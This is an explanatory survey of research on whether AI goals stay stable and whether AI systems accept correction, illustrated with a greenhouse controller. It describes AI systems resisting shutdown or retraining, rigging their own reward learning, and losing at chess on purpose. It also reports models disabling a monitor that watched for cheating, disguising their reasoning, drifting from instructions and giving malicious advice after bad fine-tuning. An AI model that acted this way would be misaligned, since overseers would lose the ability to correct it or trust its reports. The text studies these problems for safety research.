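In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that designers can keep part of an advanced AI frozen. He expects the adaptable parts to find ways around the fixed ones, or the system to persuade or bribe people to change them. He would instead give the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals change.

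The designers first need a way to measure how far apart two goals are. The metagoal is then to make sure that

change in the latest period < c × change in the period before

where c is less than 1. For example, suppose the controller's goal is a mixture of plant health and sales. If 10 percentage points of weight move from health to sales in one month and c = 0.8, fewer than 8 points can move in the next month, fewer than 6.4 in the month after that, and so on. However long this continues, the total is less than 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 points. The goal settles down, but by then nearly half of it might have changed.

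Goertzel's argument uses the contraction mapping theorem, which is about rules that bring any two starting points closer together by at least a factor c. One such rule moves the temperature halfway to 16 degrees. Starting from 20, it gives 18, then 17, and starting from 12, it gives 14, then 15. If you keep applying a rule like this, you approach the same final point wherever you start. Goertzel treats the AI's whole development as such a rule, acting on the probabilities of all the states the AI could be in, including its goals and memory.

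For this to work, the AI has to put enough effort into the metagoal, and random events must not change its goals faster than the metagoal can stabilize them. The measure of distance also has to capture the differences that matter. Goertzel lists seven ways the argument could fail, including rare catastrophes and the metagoal gradually losing influence. He calls his mathematics semi-formal and expects the goals to keep fluctuating slightly.

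The theorem also doesn't seem to match the metagoal. The metagoal requires one system's changes to get smaller, whereas the theorem requires different systems to become more alike. One controller devoted to tomatoes and another devoted to aphids could both stop changing without becoming more alike. If the theorem did apply, the two controllers would end up with the same probabilities of having each goal. The designers' choice of goal would then make no difference in the long run, which is not what people want from a stable goal.

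Another problem is that the metagoal compares the current goal with recent ones, not the original, so small random changes could accumulate, as the temperature errors did in the greenhouse without a thermometer. Another version of Goertzel's metagoal lets goals keep changing at a limited pace, but even a limit of 1 percentage point a month would allow the weight on health to fall from 100% to zero in 100 months.

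The controller could keep its goal from changing by storing a copy of the original and correcting any departure from it, as a thermostat corrects the temperature. This correction is itself negative feedback, with the original goal as the set point. An agent that keeps changing itself may need more feedback to have a stable goal.

### What stability without feedback costs

Freezing the controller does no harm as long as the grower sticks to the old variety. With the new variety, the frozen controller loses 40 healthy plants every season, or 400 over ten seasons. A controller that learned from its first bad season would lose only 40 in total.

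Learning might also ruin the controller's goal. Suppose all 95 plants would then die every season, for a total of 950. If this has probability p, the expected loss from letting the controller learn is 40 × (1 − p) + 950 × p, which is less than 400 as long as p is below about 40%. So if the world is likely to change, freezing is worthwhile only when learning is quite dangerous, but even a small risk to the goal can justify freezing if the world is likely to stay the same.

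This calculation assumes that nobody intervenes for ten years. A sensible grower would see the sick plants in the first season and install a new controller that kept the air at 16 degrees. Each controller's goal and beliefs could then stay frozen, because the grower would do the learning. Sick tomato plants are easy to recognise, but relying on a person to correct the controller would be much less reliable if it did work that people couldn't judge, or if the damage was permanent by the time they noticed it.

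## Can an AI be built to treat its goal as something still to be learned?

A grower can replace a faulty greenhouse controller only if the old one allows it. According to the goal-preservation argument, a controller whose goal concerns the future will usually have a reason to resist replacement. Designers might avoid this by building a controller that starts out uncertain about its exact goal. It could then treat a correction from the grower as information about that goal.

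### Weighing candidate goals

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, cites a 2011 suggestion by Daniel Dewey (not the philosopher John Dewey) that an agent could learn moral facts the way it learns other facts. In one version, the agent assigns a probability to each candidate utility function and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. It then scores each action by averaging the utilities the candidates give it, weighted by their probabilities.

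Suppose the greenhouse controller thinks there is an 80% chance that the grower wants leafy plants and a 20% chance that the grower wants fruiting ones. Heavy feeding would produce 100 leafy plants, 20 of which would fruit. Light feeding would produce 60 leafy plants and 90 fruiting ones. The scores are

heavy: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84

light: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 66

Then the grower marks a leafy plant without flowers as unhealthy. If the controller assigns such a mark a probability of 10% from a grower who wants leaves and 90% from one who wants fruit, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that this grower wants leaves to about 31%. Heavy feeding now scores about 45 and light feeding about 81, so the controller feeds the plants less.

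The 10% and the 90% are part of the rule for interpreting marks, which the controller must already have. If the designer had swapped the two numbers by mistake, the same mark would have raised the probability of leaves to 97%. (Petersen reads value learning as a search for coherence, but this controller just applies its rule.)

An AI that learns its values also has a reason to protect its learning rule, because its final goal is, in effect, to do well by whichever candidate goal the rule favours. *updated deference*, an essay on the limits of this approach, argues that the AI would by default resist a change to that rule just as it would resist a change to an ordinary utility function.

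### Russell's proposal

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks this won't work for powerful machines because people can rarely specify their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes instead that the machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. It should start out uncertain about what these are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

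Russell finds it odd that AI researchers accepted uncertainty about the world in the 1980s but mostly overlooked uncertainty about objectives. A program that recommends medical treatments, for example, at first lacks information about what matters to the patient, the relatives or the hospital.

This uncertainty makes a difference only if the machine can reduce it. A controller that could never learn more about the grower's wishes would act exactly like one with a fixed goal that gave 0.8 points for each leafy plant and 0.2 for each fruiting one. Russell accepts this, but thinks his model is different because the machine keeps receiving information from people about their preferences while it runs.

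He describes the situation as an assistance game with two players, a human who knows what counts as winning and a robot that doesn't but must help the human win. The human may act differently because the robot is watching, for instance by showing it what to do. The robot will generally avoid disturbing things whose value it doesn't know.

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, welcome this as a step away from purely instrumental reasoning but think Russell should have gone further, because his machine would help people get something pointless if they wanted it. Wright and Sparks want machines that can judge for themselves which ends are good. They are right that Russell's machine does not evaluate whether it should serve human preferences. But they would still need to explain how a machine could recognise a good reason to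 adopt an end, and a machine that was wrong about this might be harder to correct than Russell's.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, asks whether such a machine would let someone switch it off. The machine can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it or press the off switch. Its goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain how good the action would be.

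Say the controller is considering a new pesticide. There is a 60% chance that using it would be worth 10 to the grower and a 40% chance that it would be worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the controller waits for a grower who judges wrongly 5% of the time, it can expect

0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.3

The machine should therefore wait for the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options if the person always judges correctly, and that it is strictly better if the machine also thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps because the person's decision gives the machine information about the action. A lightning strike that might switch the machine off gives it no such information, so the machine would have no reason to leave itself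 exposed to lightning.

As the controller becomes more confident, however, the advantage of waiting disappears.

| Probability that the pesticide is good | Act immediately | Switch off | Wait for the grower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.4 |

At 99%, the grower's ability to stop a bad pesticide still has a small expected benefit, but the expected loss from the grower mistakenly stopping a good one is larger. The two are equal at about 97.4%, or at about 99.5% if the grower were wrong only 1% of the time.

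Sometimes the machine should stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to let the toddler switch the car off. Designers also can't simply make the machine extremely uncertain about its goal. In the paper's simulations, machines with more uncertainty than the evidence justified were easier to correct but less useful, and they lost more usefulness when they had more actions to choose from.

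The game also assumes that the person has all the information the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, point out that a powerful AI might have vast amounts of information that people lack. If a probe has detected rot in the roots while the grower sees only green leaves, the controller may take an order to stop treatment as evidence only that the grower doesn't know about the rot.

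### When the machine has learned what it needs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limitation of their game, where the machine can learn about its goal only from the person's decision about the switch. With other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. *Updated deference* generalizes this into an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference.

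Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with equal probability. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch, so the AI concludes that blue was wrong. If it now guesses between the other two, it has a 50% chance of being right. Suppose that people, left to themselves, would achieve 70% of what the AI could achieve if it knew the right answer. Then being switched off is worth 0.7 to the AI and guessing is worth 0.5, so it should let the programmer switch it off.

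But the AI can do better by staying on, finding out which of the two things people want, and then making it, which is worth almost 1. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist being switched off even while it is still uncertain.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI believe it can't learn the answer from people. But then it would have no reason to think people's choices would be better than its own by the right standard, and it would act on the average of the candidate standards, as Russell's own point about irreducible uncertainty implies.

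This would matter little if the AI's learning rule led it to what people really want, but in the example, people don't want a world full of paperclips or staples of any colour. In the discussion of *Updated Deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, a commenter says that designers therefore still need a rule that gives the right answer once all the evidence is in. Many researchers had hoped that an AI that accepts correction would spare them from finding such a rule.

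In an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell rejected the complaint that giving an AI a rule for learning human preferences only moves the problem up a level. He compared it to being asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule would almost certainly be much simpler than the preferences themselves, but said that an AI following a wrong rule will still refuse to be switched off.

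Russell also argued that the AI would let itself be switched off, because it would start with a weak prior and only gradually become confident. This could be true for a while. In the pesticide example, the controller defers at 60% and at 90%, and people might use that time to find mistakes in its learning rule. They have less time if the AI learns quickly or can easily learn without them. A fast learner that can read all the grower's old letters may not need to wait for the grower.

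Russell says the proof that a robot in an assistance game will benefit people, or at least not harm them, depends on assumptions about the robot's prior. If the controller assigns zero probability to the grower wanting a beautiful greenhouse, Bayes' rule can't raise that probability, whatever the grower says.

### A mistake in the rule

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much damage one programming error can do in an assistance game, originally called a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game. In one example, a machine can choose a safe option, worth 1 to the person, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the machine scores the −50 outcome as +54.

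The faulty machine values the risky option at either 2 or 54. Both are higher than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever the person tells it. This mistake leads to disaster in 5% of all cases, which lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so they are better off not playing.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because a faulty machine has no reason to stop. If the designers hard-code the machine to stop when told to, the person can ask for the safe option and shut the machine down if it does something else. The payoff is then 1 in the 90% of cases where the machine works and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can.

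Carey also considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. If the reward is large, the machine shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly equals what it would have got by carrying on, it is indifferent to being shut down, but this indifference is fragile. The machine avoids the switch if doing so brings a small benefit, perhaps because it can use the parts for something else, and leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward.

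According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review*, researchers have disagreed over whether treating a shutdown order as evidence about what people want is an advantage or a flaw in such machines. It seems to be an advantage when the machine's model of people is right but a flaw when the model is wrong, which is when people mostly need an off switch. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and that would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors. The machine would also need some small incentive to keep the module.

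### Choosing one's own feedback

Even a machine with no programming errors may have a reason to influence the feedback that defines its goal. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) imagine a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who will adopt whichever goal a parent recommends. The banker's goal is easier to achieve, so the child would score 10 for pursuing it and 1 for pursuing the doctor's. If the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child should ask the mother to get the higher score, but would then be choosing its goal rather than learning it.

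Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which goal it should expect, on average, to end up with. An agent that learns this way may even do things that are bad by every goal it is considering. Suppose the child loses a point for asking the mother, whatever the child becomes. The child still asks her, because that leaves 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 for asking the father.

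An AI can still manipulate the learning process when the average goal stays the same. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse this goal so that it wants its own side to lose, without changing which side it plays. Either way, it's equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process isn't riggable. But it will reverse its goal, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

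To rule this out, the learning process has to be uninfluenceable. This means that facts about the world that the agent can't change determine how likely each goal is to be the right one, and that the agent's evidence only helps it find out what those facts are:

P(goal, given the evidence) = sum over possible worlds of P(goal, given that world) × P(that world, given the evidence)

If the child's parents always agree, for example, asking either one reveals what both think, so the child gains nothing by choosing which one to ask. Learning about the goal is then just a kind of belief updating.

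Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world, with money one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. Each step reduced the agent's score by 0.1, and the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The ordinary learner asked neither of them, to keep the probability of the banker's goal at one half, and took the money. It scored this at 4.9, but the score by the correct goal was −0.1. A learner with an uninfluenceable process went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary learner asked the father because he was closer, and averaged 2.45 by the correct goal. The other learner walked further to ask the mother and averaged 5.0.

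They also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If we tell an agent to pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own goal there. We could instead tell it to pursue the goal that someone would have written if we had never turned it on. The agent could still put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what the person would have written.

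This solution excludes a lot of useful feedback. A grower who watches the controller may realise that healthy plants aren't enough, because the greenhouse has become too hot to visit. If the controller pursues what the grower would have said had the controller never been turned on, it will ignore this, since the grower would never have had that experience. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. The designers therefore have to settle a lot in advance, including exactly what counts as asking someone a question.

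### Making refusal free and then rewarding acceptance

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) starts with almost any goal and rebuilds it so that the agent has no reason to resist updates sent through a designated channel, such as a console that only the grower can use. Unlike the off-switch argument, this approach doesn't rely on the agent valuing corrections as information. The off-switch argument applies only to an AI that is already trying to do what some person wants, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

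Each time the agent acts, it also chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives through the channel, and there is no penalty for refusing. The agent therefore never has to do anything elaborate, like cutting a cable, to keep its goal, though letting it refuse freely sounds like the opposite of what the designers want.

The agent then gets a new goal, which concerns only the reward for its present action. That reward is a prediction of how well the action would serve the original goal in the long run if the agent refused all updates. It gets this reward even if it accepts them, and a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

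reward = predicted value under the original goal if it refuses + δ if it accepts

Suppose δ is 1, the original goal is healthy plants, and there is a 50% chance that the grower will send the sales update from earlier, which would leave 40 plants healthy instead of 95. The controller could first cut the cable to the console, but it would lose 5 plants in the time this takes.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
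|---|---|---|
| Work normally and refuse updates | 95 | 95 |
| Work normally and accept updates | 67.5 | 96 |
| Cut the cable and refuse updates | 90 | 90 |
| Cut the cable and accept updates | 90 | 91 |

The controller works normally with either goal, but it would refuse updates with the original one and accepts them with the new one. It also doesn't try to provoke an update, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

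Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't directly value the agent having a particular goal. Until an update arrives, the agent serves the original goal as well as it would have without the change, as long as its surroundings respond to its actions and not to its goal. No other goal that leaves the agent equally open to updates would do better. The agent also has no reason to resist an update that interrupts an action, or to tamper with its own goal. It gets its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so nothing it does can change that reward.

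In one of Hudson's experiments, simulated agents had to cross two tiles that could shut them down, but only one tile was a designated shutdown channel. The agents could disable either tile by pressing a button. Agents with the transformed goal accepted a designated shutdown in about 90% of test runs, nearly every time they received one. No other method reached 10%. Agents that the designers had made unable to refuse a shutdown learned to disable the designated tile in most runs.

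In another experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking supervised fruit could trigger an update. Where fruit was plentiful, agents trained in the ordinary way picked nearly eight supervised fruits each and refused about 95% of the updates. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly avoided the supervised fruit. The transformed agents accepted about 98% of updates. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well where fruit was plentiful, but not where it was scarce.

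Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would stop them if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could turn the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time. That rate fell to 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost zero.

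This last result mostly shows that the models followed instructions. The ordinary prompt told them to avoid getting caught, while the new one told them to act as though they would disable the monitor but not actually do it. Hudson suggests that training a model on the transformed goal would probably have a more robust effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

The proofs also depend on conditions that may be hard to meet. If the agent can block updates without giving anything up, for example because the cable lies where it was going to dig anyway, the new goal gives it no reason to avoid blocking them. The agent might also do serious damage before anyone sends an update. A controller with a transformed goal of growing aphids would fill the greenhouse with aphids until the grower intervened. Hudson extends the method to agents that create other agents, but this requires designers to be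 able to list the actions that would create agents that resist updates.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, in a class of environments where an agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward, no single reward can guarantee every property researchers want from a correctable agent if the agent maximises that reward's discounted total. It proposes giving the agent several rewards in a strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. The proof may not apply to Hudson's method, because the transformed agent doesn't add up future rewards.

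### Which kinds of openness last

Suppose that after ten years the grower sells the greenhouse to a cooperative, and its members want the controller to learn from them instead. A value learner whose rule refers to the original grower would treat this as a threat to its goal. It may have revised its conclusions about tomatoes a hundred times, but it would still judge the new rule by the old one. This gives it a reason to protect the old rule, which keeps it open to evidence about its goal but also makes it resist a different rule.

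An uncertain controller of Russell's kind might welcome the change in its first year, if it took the grower's decision to sell as evidence about what the grower wanted. By the tenth year, it might know the grower's preferences so well that it expected the cooperative only to make things worse. The controller becomes less willing to defer as it learns. A riggable learner would accept the new owners if their goal was easier to achieve, and might look for still easier goals.

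A controller with Hudson's transformed goal would accept the change at any time, however confident it was, as long as the instruction came through the designated channel. It would also have no reason to make itself less open to changes. Its reward is calculated as if it will keep pursuing the original goal, so it gains nothing by actually switching back. But it would also accept an update telling it to refuse all later ones, which would end its openness. Hudson warns that whoever controls the channel could redirect an AI from a goal that benefits society to one that serves private interests. The cooperative would need to make sure that the old owner had handed over every key to the console.

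## How stable are the goals that training gives to AI systems?

The agents in the formal models have goals that somebody wrote down, but developers can't write a goal directly into a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. They train it first to predict enormous amounts of text, then to behave like a helpful assistant. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses. Any goals the model ends up with come from this process.

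More training could change those goals by changing the weights. The model's behaviour can also change through its context, which is all the text available to it at a given moment, including its instructions and the results of its earlier actions. A long task adds to the context but normally doesn't change the weights. Whether the model would try to prevent either kind of change is a separate question.

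### Why feedback would produce a goal that feedback can't change

Training consists entirely of feedback, so nostalgebraist asked why it should produce a system with a goal that no feedback can change. People became far more capable than other apes without such a goal. The argument for goal preservation doesn't explain why training would produce one, because it applies only to agents that already judge the future by a definite goal.

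One answer is that an agent with changing goals would benefit from fixing them. Suppose training has produced a greenhouse controller that pursues plant health in odd weeks and sales in even weeks. Each week it undoes much of the previous week's work, and it ends the season with 50 healthy plants and 50 crates of tomatoes sold. If it gave both aims equal weight every week, it could have 70 of each. Each version of the controller would most like its own goal to take over completely, but both would prefer the combined goal to continued switching, so both have a reason to adopt that goal and protect it.

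This explains how a fixed goal could come out of a process that didn't aim at one. The goal might be hard to predict, since it would depend on which motives were strongest when the agent became able to change itself. But the agent would have to notice the conflict, foresee the effects of a change and have the means to make it. Until then, it could be very capable and still open to correction. (It wouldn't necessarily be harmless, because money and computing power would help with most of the goals it might have next.)

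Another view is that training gives a system many values, each tied to certain situations, with no final goal above them. Reward strengthens whatever worked at the time. A greenhouse controller might learn to favour airflow on humid days and warmth on frosty nights without learning how to rank them. If the greenhouse floods, neither value is much use, so the controller may need a new one. Guided by its old values, it will favour one that doesn't interfere with them in familiar conditions. People seem to do this when they adopt a moral principle to help them choose between charities, then qualify it when they notice that it would also require them to steal.

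On this view, an AI's values would keep changing as it met new situations, though its existing values would limit the change. Dewey thought people revise their ends in a similar way. But a system that starts with many values could still end up with something like a fixed goal. As it kept settling conflicts among those values, it might eventually act as though it had a single utility function, for example by always trading airflow against warmth at the same rate.

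Another argument is that an advanced AI will have to learn its utility function because nobody could write one for it. If a designer scored what the controller's sensors receive, the plants would stop affecting the score whenever the camera turned away, and a new camera could change every score. If the designer instead scored the controller's internal picture of the world, the scoring could break when that picture changed, as it did for the diamond maker. It is much easier to collect examples, score them, and train part of the system to score everything else. Experience can then change the utility function. The designer can correct mistakes with new examples, but a run of strange experiences can also introduce mistakes.

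This is a good argument that the goal will come from feedback, but it doesn't follow that feedback will keep changing the goal. A designer can train the scoring part for a year and then freeze it, which leaves the system with a utility function as fixed as one written by hand.

A learned utility function also contains errors, and planning tends to favor plans whose scores are too high. Suppose the controller compares 1,000 plans that would all leave 50 healthy plants, and its scores are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10. The highest-scoring plan will typically score about 82, compared with about 65 if there were only 10 plans. The error is harmless here because all the plans are equally good. But if some unusual plans are terrible and the scoring is least reliable for unusual plans, a more thorough search is more likely to pick a terrible one.

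An agent can pursue a mistaken utility function coherently. If the scoring part gives its highest marks to a certain picture on the camera, the controller can make careful plans to keep that picture there. So an AI that exploits errors in its own scoring may not behave erratically, although some people expect it to and find that partly reassuring compared with an AI that competently pursues an alien goal.

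### Goals given in a prompt

Experiments on language models can't yet show what training will do to much more advanced systems. In many of them, researchers give a model a goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context. They then measure goal drift, the model's tendency to move away from that goal as the task goes on.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four language models as managers of an investment fund in a simulated stock market. In some runs the model's goal was to maximise profit, and in others it was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Every quarter, the model received new share prices and could buy or sell shares. It also received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, though none directly told it to switch.

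To score drift, the researchers compared how much money a model put into suitable shares with and without this pressure. For example, a model that put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

With a simple prompt, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. The scores fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the model's only goal and that it should ignore the other one. Some of the drift may therefore have come from how the model interpreted the simple prompt. A fund manager told to make a profit might reasonably listen to worried investors unless told not to.

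In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for a while as a means to cutting emissions, and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The models were generally better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones they already had.

Arike and colleagues tested whether the models had lost track of instructions that were a long way back in the context. They replaced the profit phase with an equally long stretch of a single repeated token, which is a word or part of a word, and this caused much less drift. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with meaningless text, and drift grew with the number of such replies. The models seemed to be copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, but the evidence is only suggestive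 because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

Newer models do better at the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran it on models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, with the goal of maximising profit. Apart from small fluctuations, all the newer models kept to the goal for 30 quarters. They were then given a fund that GPT-4o mini had been managing after it had drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Models that reason in writing before they act resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal. In a longer test that also involved switching goals, only GPT-5.1 did.

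A model that takes over a fund in this way has a context full of actions that look like its own. It can read the original instruction, but it has learned from its training text that what comes next usually resembles what came before. This drift could spread if companies let one AI agent finish another's work, since the second agent may repeat the first one's mistakes even if it would never have made them itself.

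The same tendency can make a goal too stable. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. These two models may not have detected the edit, or may have given more weight to their earlier actions. If the edit had been made to correct a mistake, it would not have changed what they did.

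In the second setting, a simulated emergency room, the models had instructions to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but received messages urging them to treat the sickest first. Most of the recent models stuck to the instructions. They also recovered better than in the first setting after taking over from GPT-4o mini, possibly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. A low drift score here means that the model kept putting insured patients first, even though many people would prefer that it didn't.

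### When the prompt conflicts with trained values

A model that drifts from its prompt may be returning to values it learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three coding agents, GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent received twelve programming requests in a row, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, the code contained comments in favour of the other value.

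The instruction favouring speed told the agent to save time by not rechecking a user's login before sensitive operations. Under pressure from comments about security, GPT-5 mini followed this instruction at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking it in every run. There was little drift when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 showed the same asymmetry with privacy. They gave up an instruction to pass on users' data without anonymising it, but mostly kept an instruction to anonymise it. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the reverse pattern, drifting away from privacy.

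Saebo and colleagues conclude that the agents hold some values more strongly than others, and that those values can override the prompt. The asymmetry suggests that the prompt isn't the only source of an agent's goals. But some of the comments also gave the agents new information about what their employer might want. One was written as a mandatory notice from the legal department, warning of large fines if the code released data that wasn't anonymous. An agent whose only aim was to serve the company might decide that the notice had replaced the earlier instruction. We therefore can't tell from the number of violations whether an agent was following its own values or trying to guess the company's.

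The difference matters for safety. If the agent is following its own values, users can't rely on it to obey instructions that conflict with them. If it is guessing what the company wants, anyone who can add a comment to the code can mislead it. Both could also be true. Three models, three pairs of values and ten runs of each experiment are too few to tell how common either problem is.

### Long tasks and changes of plan

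The stock market and the code comments were designed to tempt the models. Ordinary long tasks may tempt them less. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games over several hours, making about a thousand calls to a language model per run. The software had to compact the agent's context several times, replacing older material with something shorter. The researchers measured whether the agent was still working on what the user had asked for, which they called goal retention. It was between 96% and 100% over full runs, and at least 94% on the largest tasks.

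The agents followed their original plans less closely towards the end. On the largest tasks, one model's adherence to its plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, while its goal retention stayed at 100%. Most of the unplanned work still served the goal, and someone had typically approved it after the agent wrote the plan.

It isn't always easy to tell a change of plan from a change of goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed test for telling them apart. A military agent might reorder its priorities because it has received new intelligence, or because it has misunderstood what its commander wanted. Either way, an observer sees only that the agent has stopped doing one thing and started doing another.

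Even an agent that stays on the right task may not finish it. In *Push Your Agent* (2026), by Cai, Zhu and colleagues, coding agents had to collect a set number of distinct, valid items and continue until a separate program confirmed the total. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved many tasks that asked for 50 items, but when the target was 100, they succeeded in only 3 of 9 attempts in each version of the test. These results measure persistence but don't show what the agents were ultimately trying to do, because an agent that wrongly reports that it has finished might have lost count or might have settled for looking finished.

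*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that a single drift score would combine. In commitment drift, the agent's later contexts no longer contain its goal. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the agent no longer connects it to the thing it is about. Suppose the greenhouse controller is a language model told to save the seedlings in bed 4. If the instruction disappears from its context, it may stop trying to save any seedlings. It may also keep the instruction but mix up the beds, and so try to save the wrong seedlings.

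Compaction is one way the instruction can be lost. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes how this could shift an agent's objective without anyone noticing. Restoring the original instruction after each compaction would help with commitment drift, but it would do little for a controller that still had the instruction and was looking at the wrong bed.

All of these experiments measure how models behave when given a goal in the context. If a model stops minimising emissions, that doesn't show that its final goal has changed, because minimising emissions may never have been its final goal. It may have been trying to follow instructions, to please whoever wrote to it last, or to continue the text plausibly. Keeping to the instruction for 100,000 tokens doesn't show that a model cares about emissions either. Arike and colleagues say that they studied goals from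 prompts, not goals the models had acquired in training.

The distinction between context and training may also become less clear. *Artificial Id* (2026) mentions recent research on agents that keep memories, collect skills or continue training over long periods of use, including research on their alignment getting worse as they adapt. An agent that trains on its own past work could turn a temporary pattern in its context into a lasting change in its weights. For example, if the controller spent a week saving the wrong bed and then trained on that week's work, it might learn to prefer that bed.

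### How narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Training can change a model much more deeply than a prompt can, sometimes in ways that have little to do with the training task. Betley and colleagues found that after they trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and found that many other kinds of bad training also cause it.

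The researchers had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 6,000 questions on each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on these answers, giving each copy a relatively short course of further training on one subject. All the copies became broadly misaligned. When one that had trained on bad advice about cars was asked for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers didn't have this effect.

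Reward alone was enough to cause general misalignment in another model, o3-mini. Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for incorrect answers that it had produced itself. The reward was only a number, so it contained far less information than thousands of sample answers. The researchers take this as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

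They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. Of the 2.1 million features, ten had a particularly strong influence on misalignment. The most important one seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it in the misaligned copies improved their behavior. The written reasoning of some versions of o3-mini trained on bad answers also described the model as having a "bad boy" persona.

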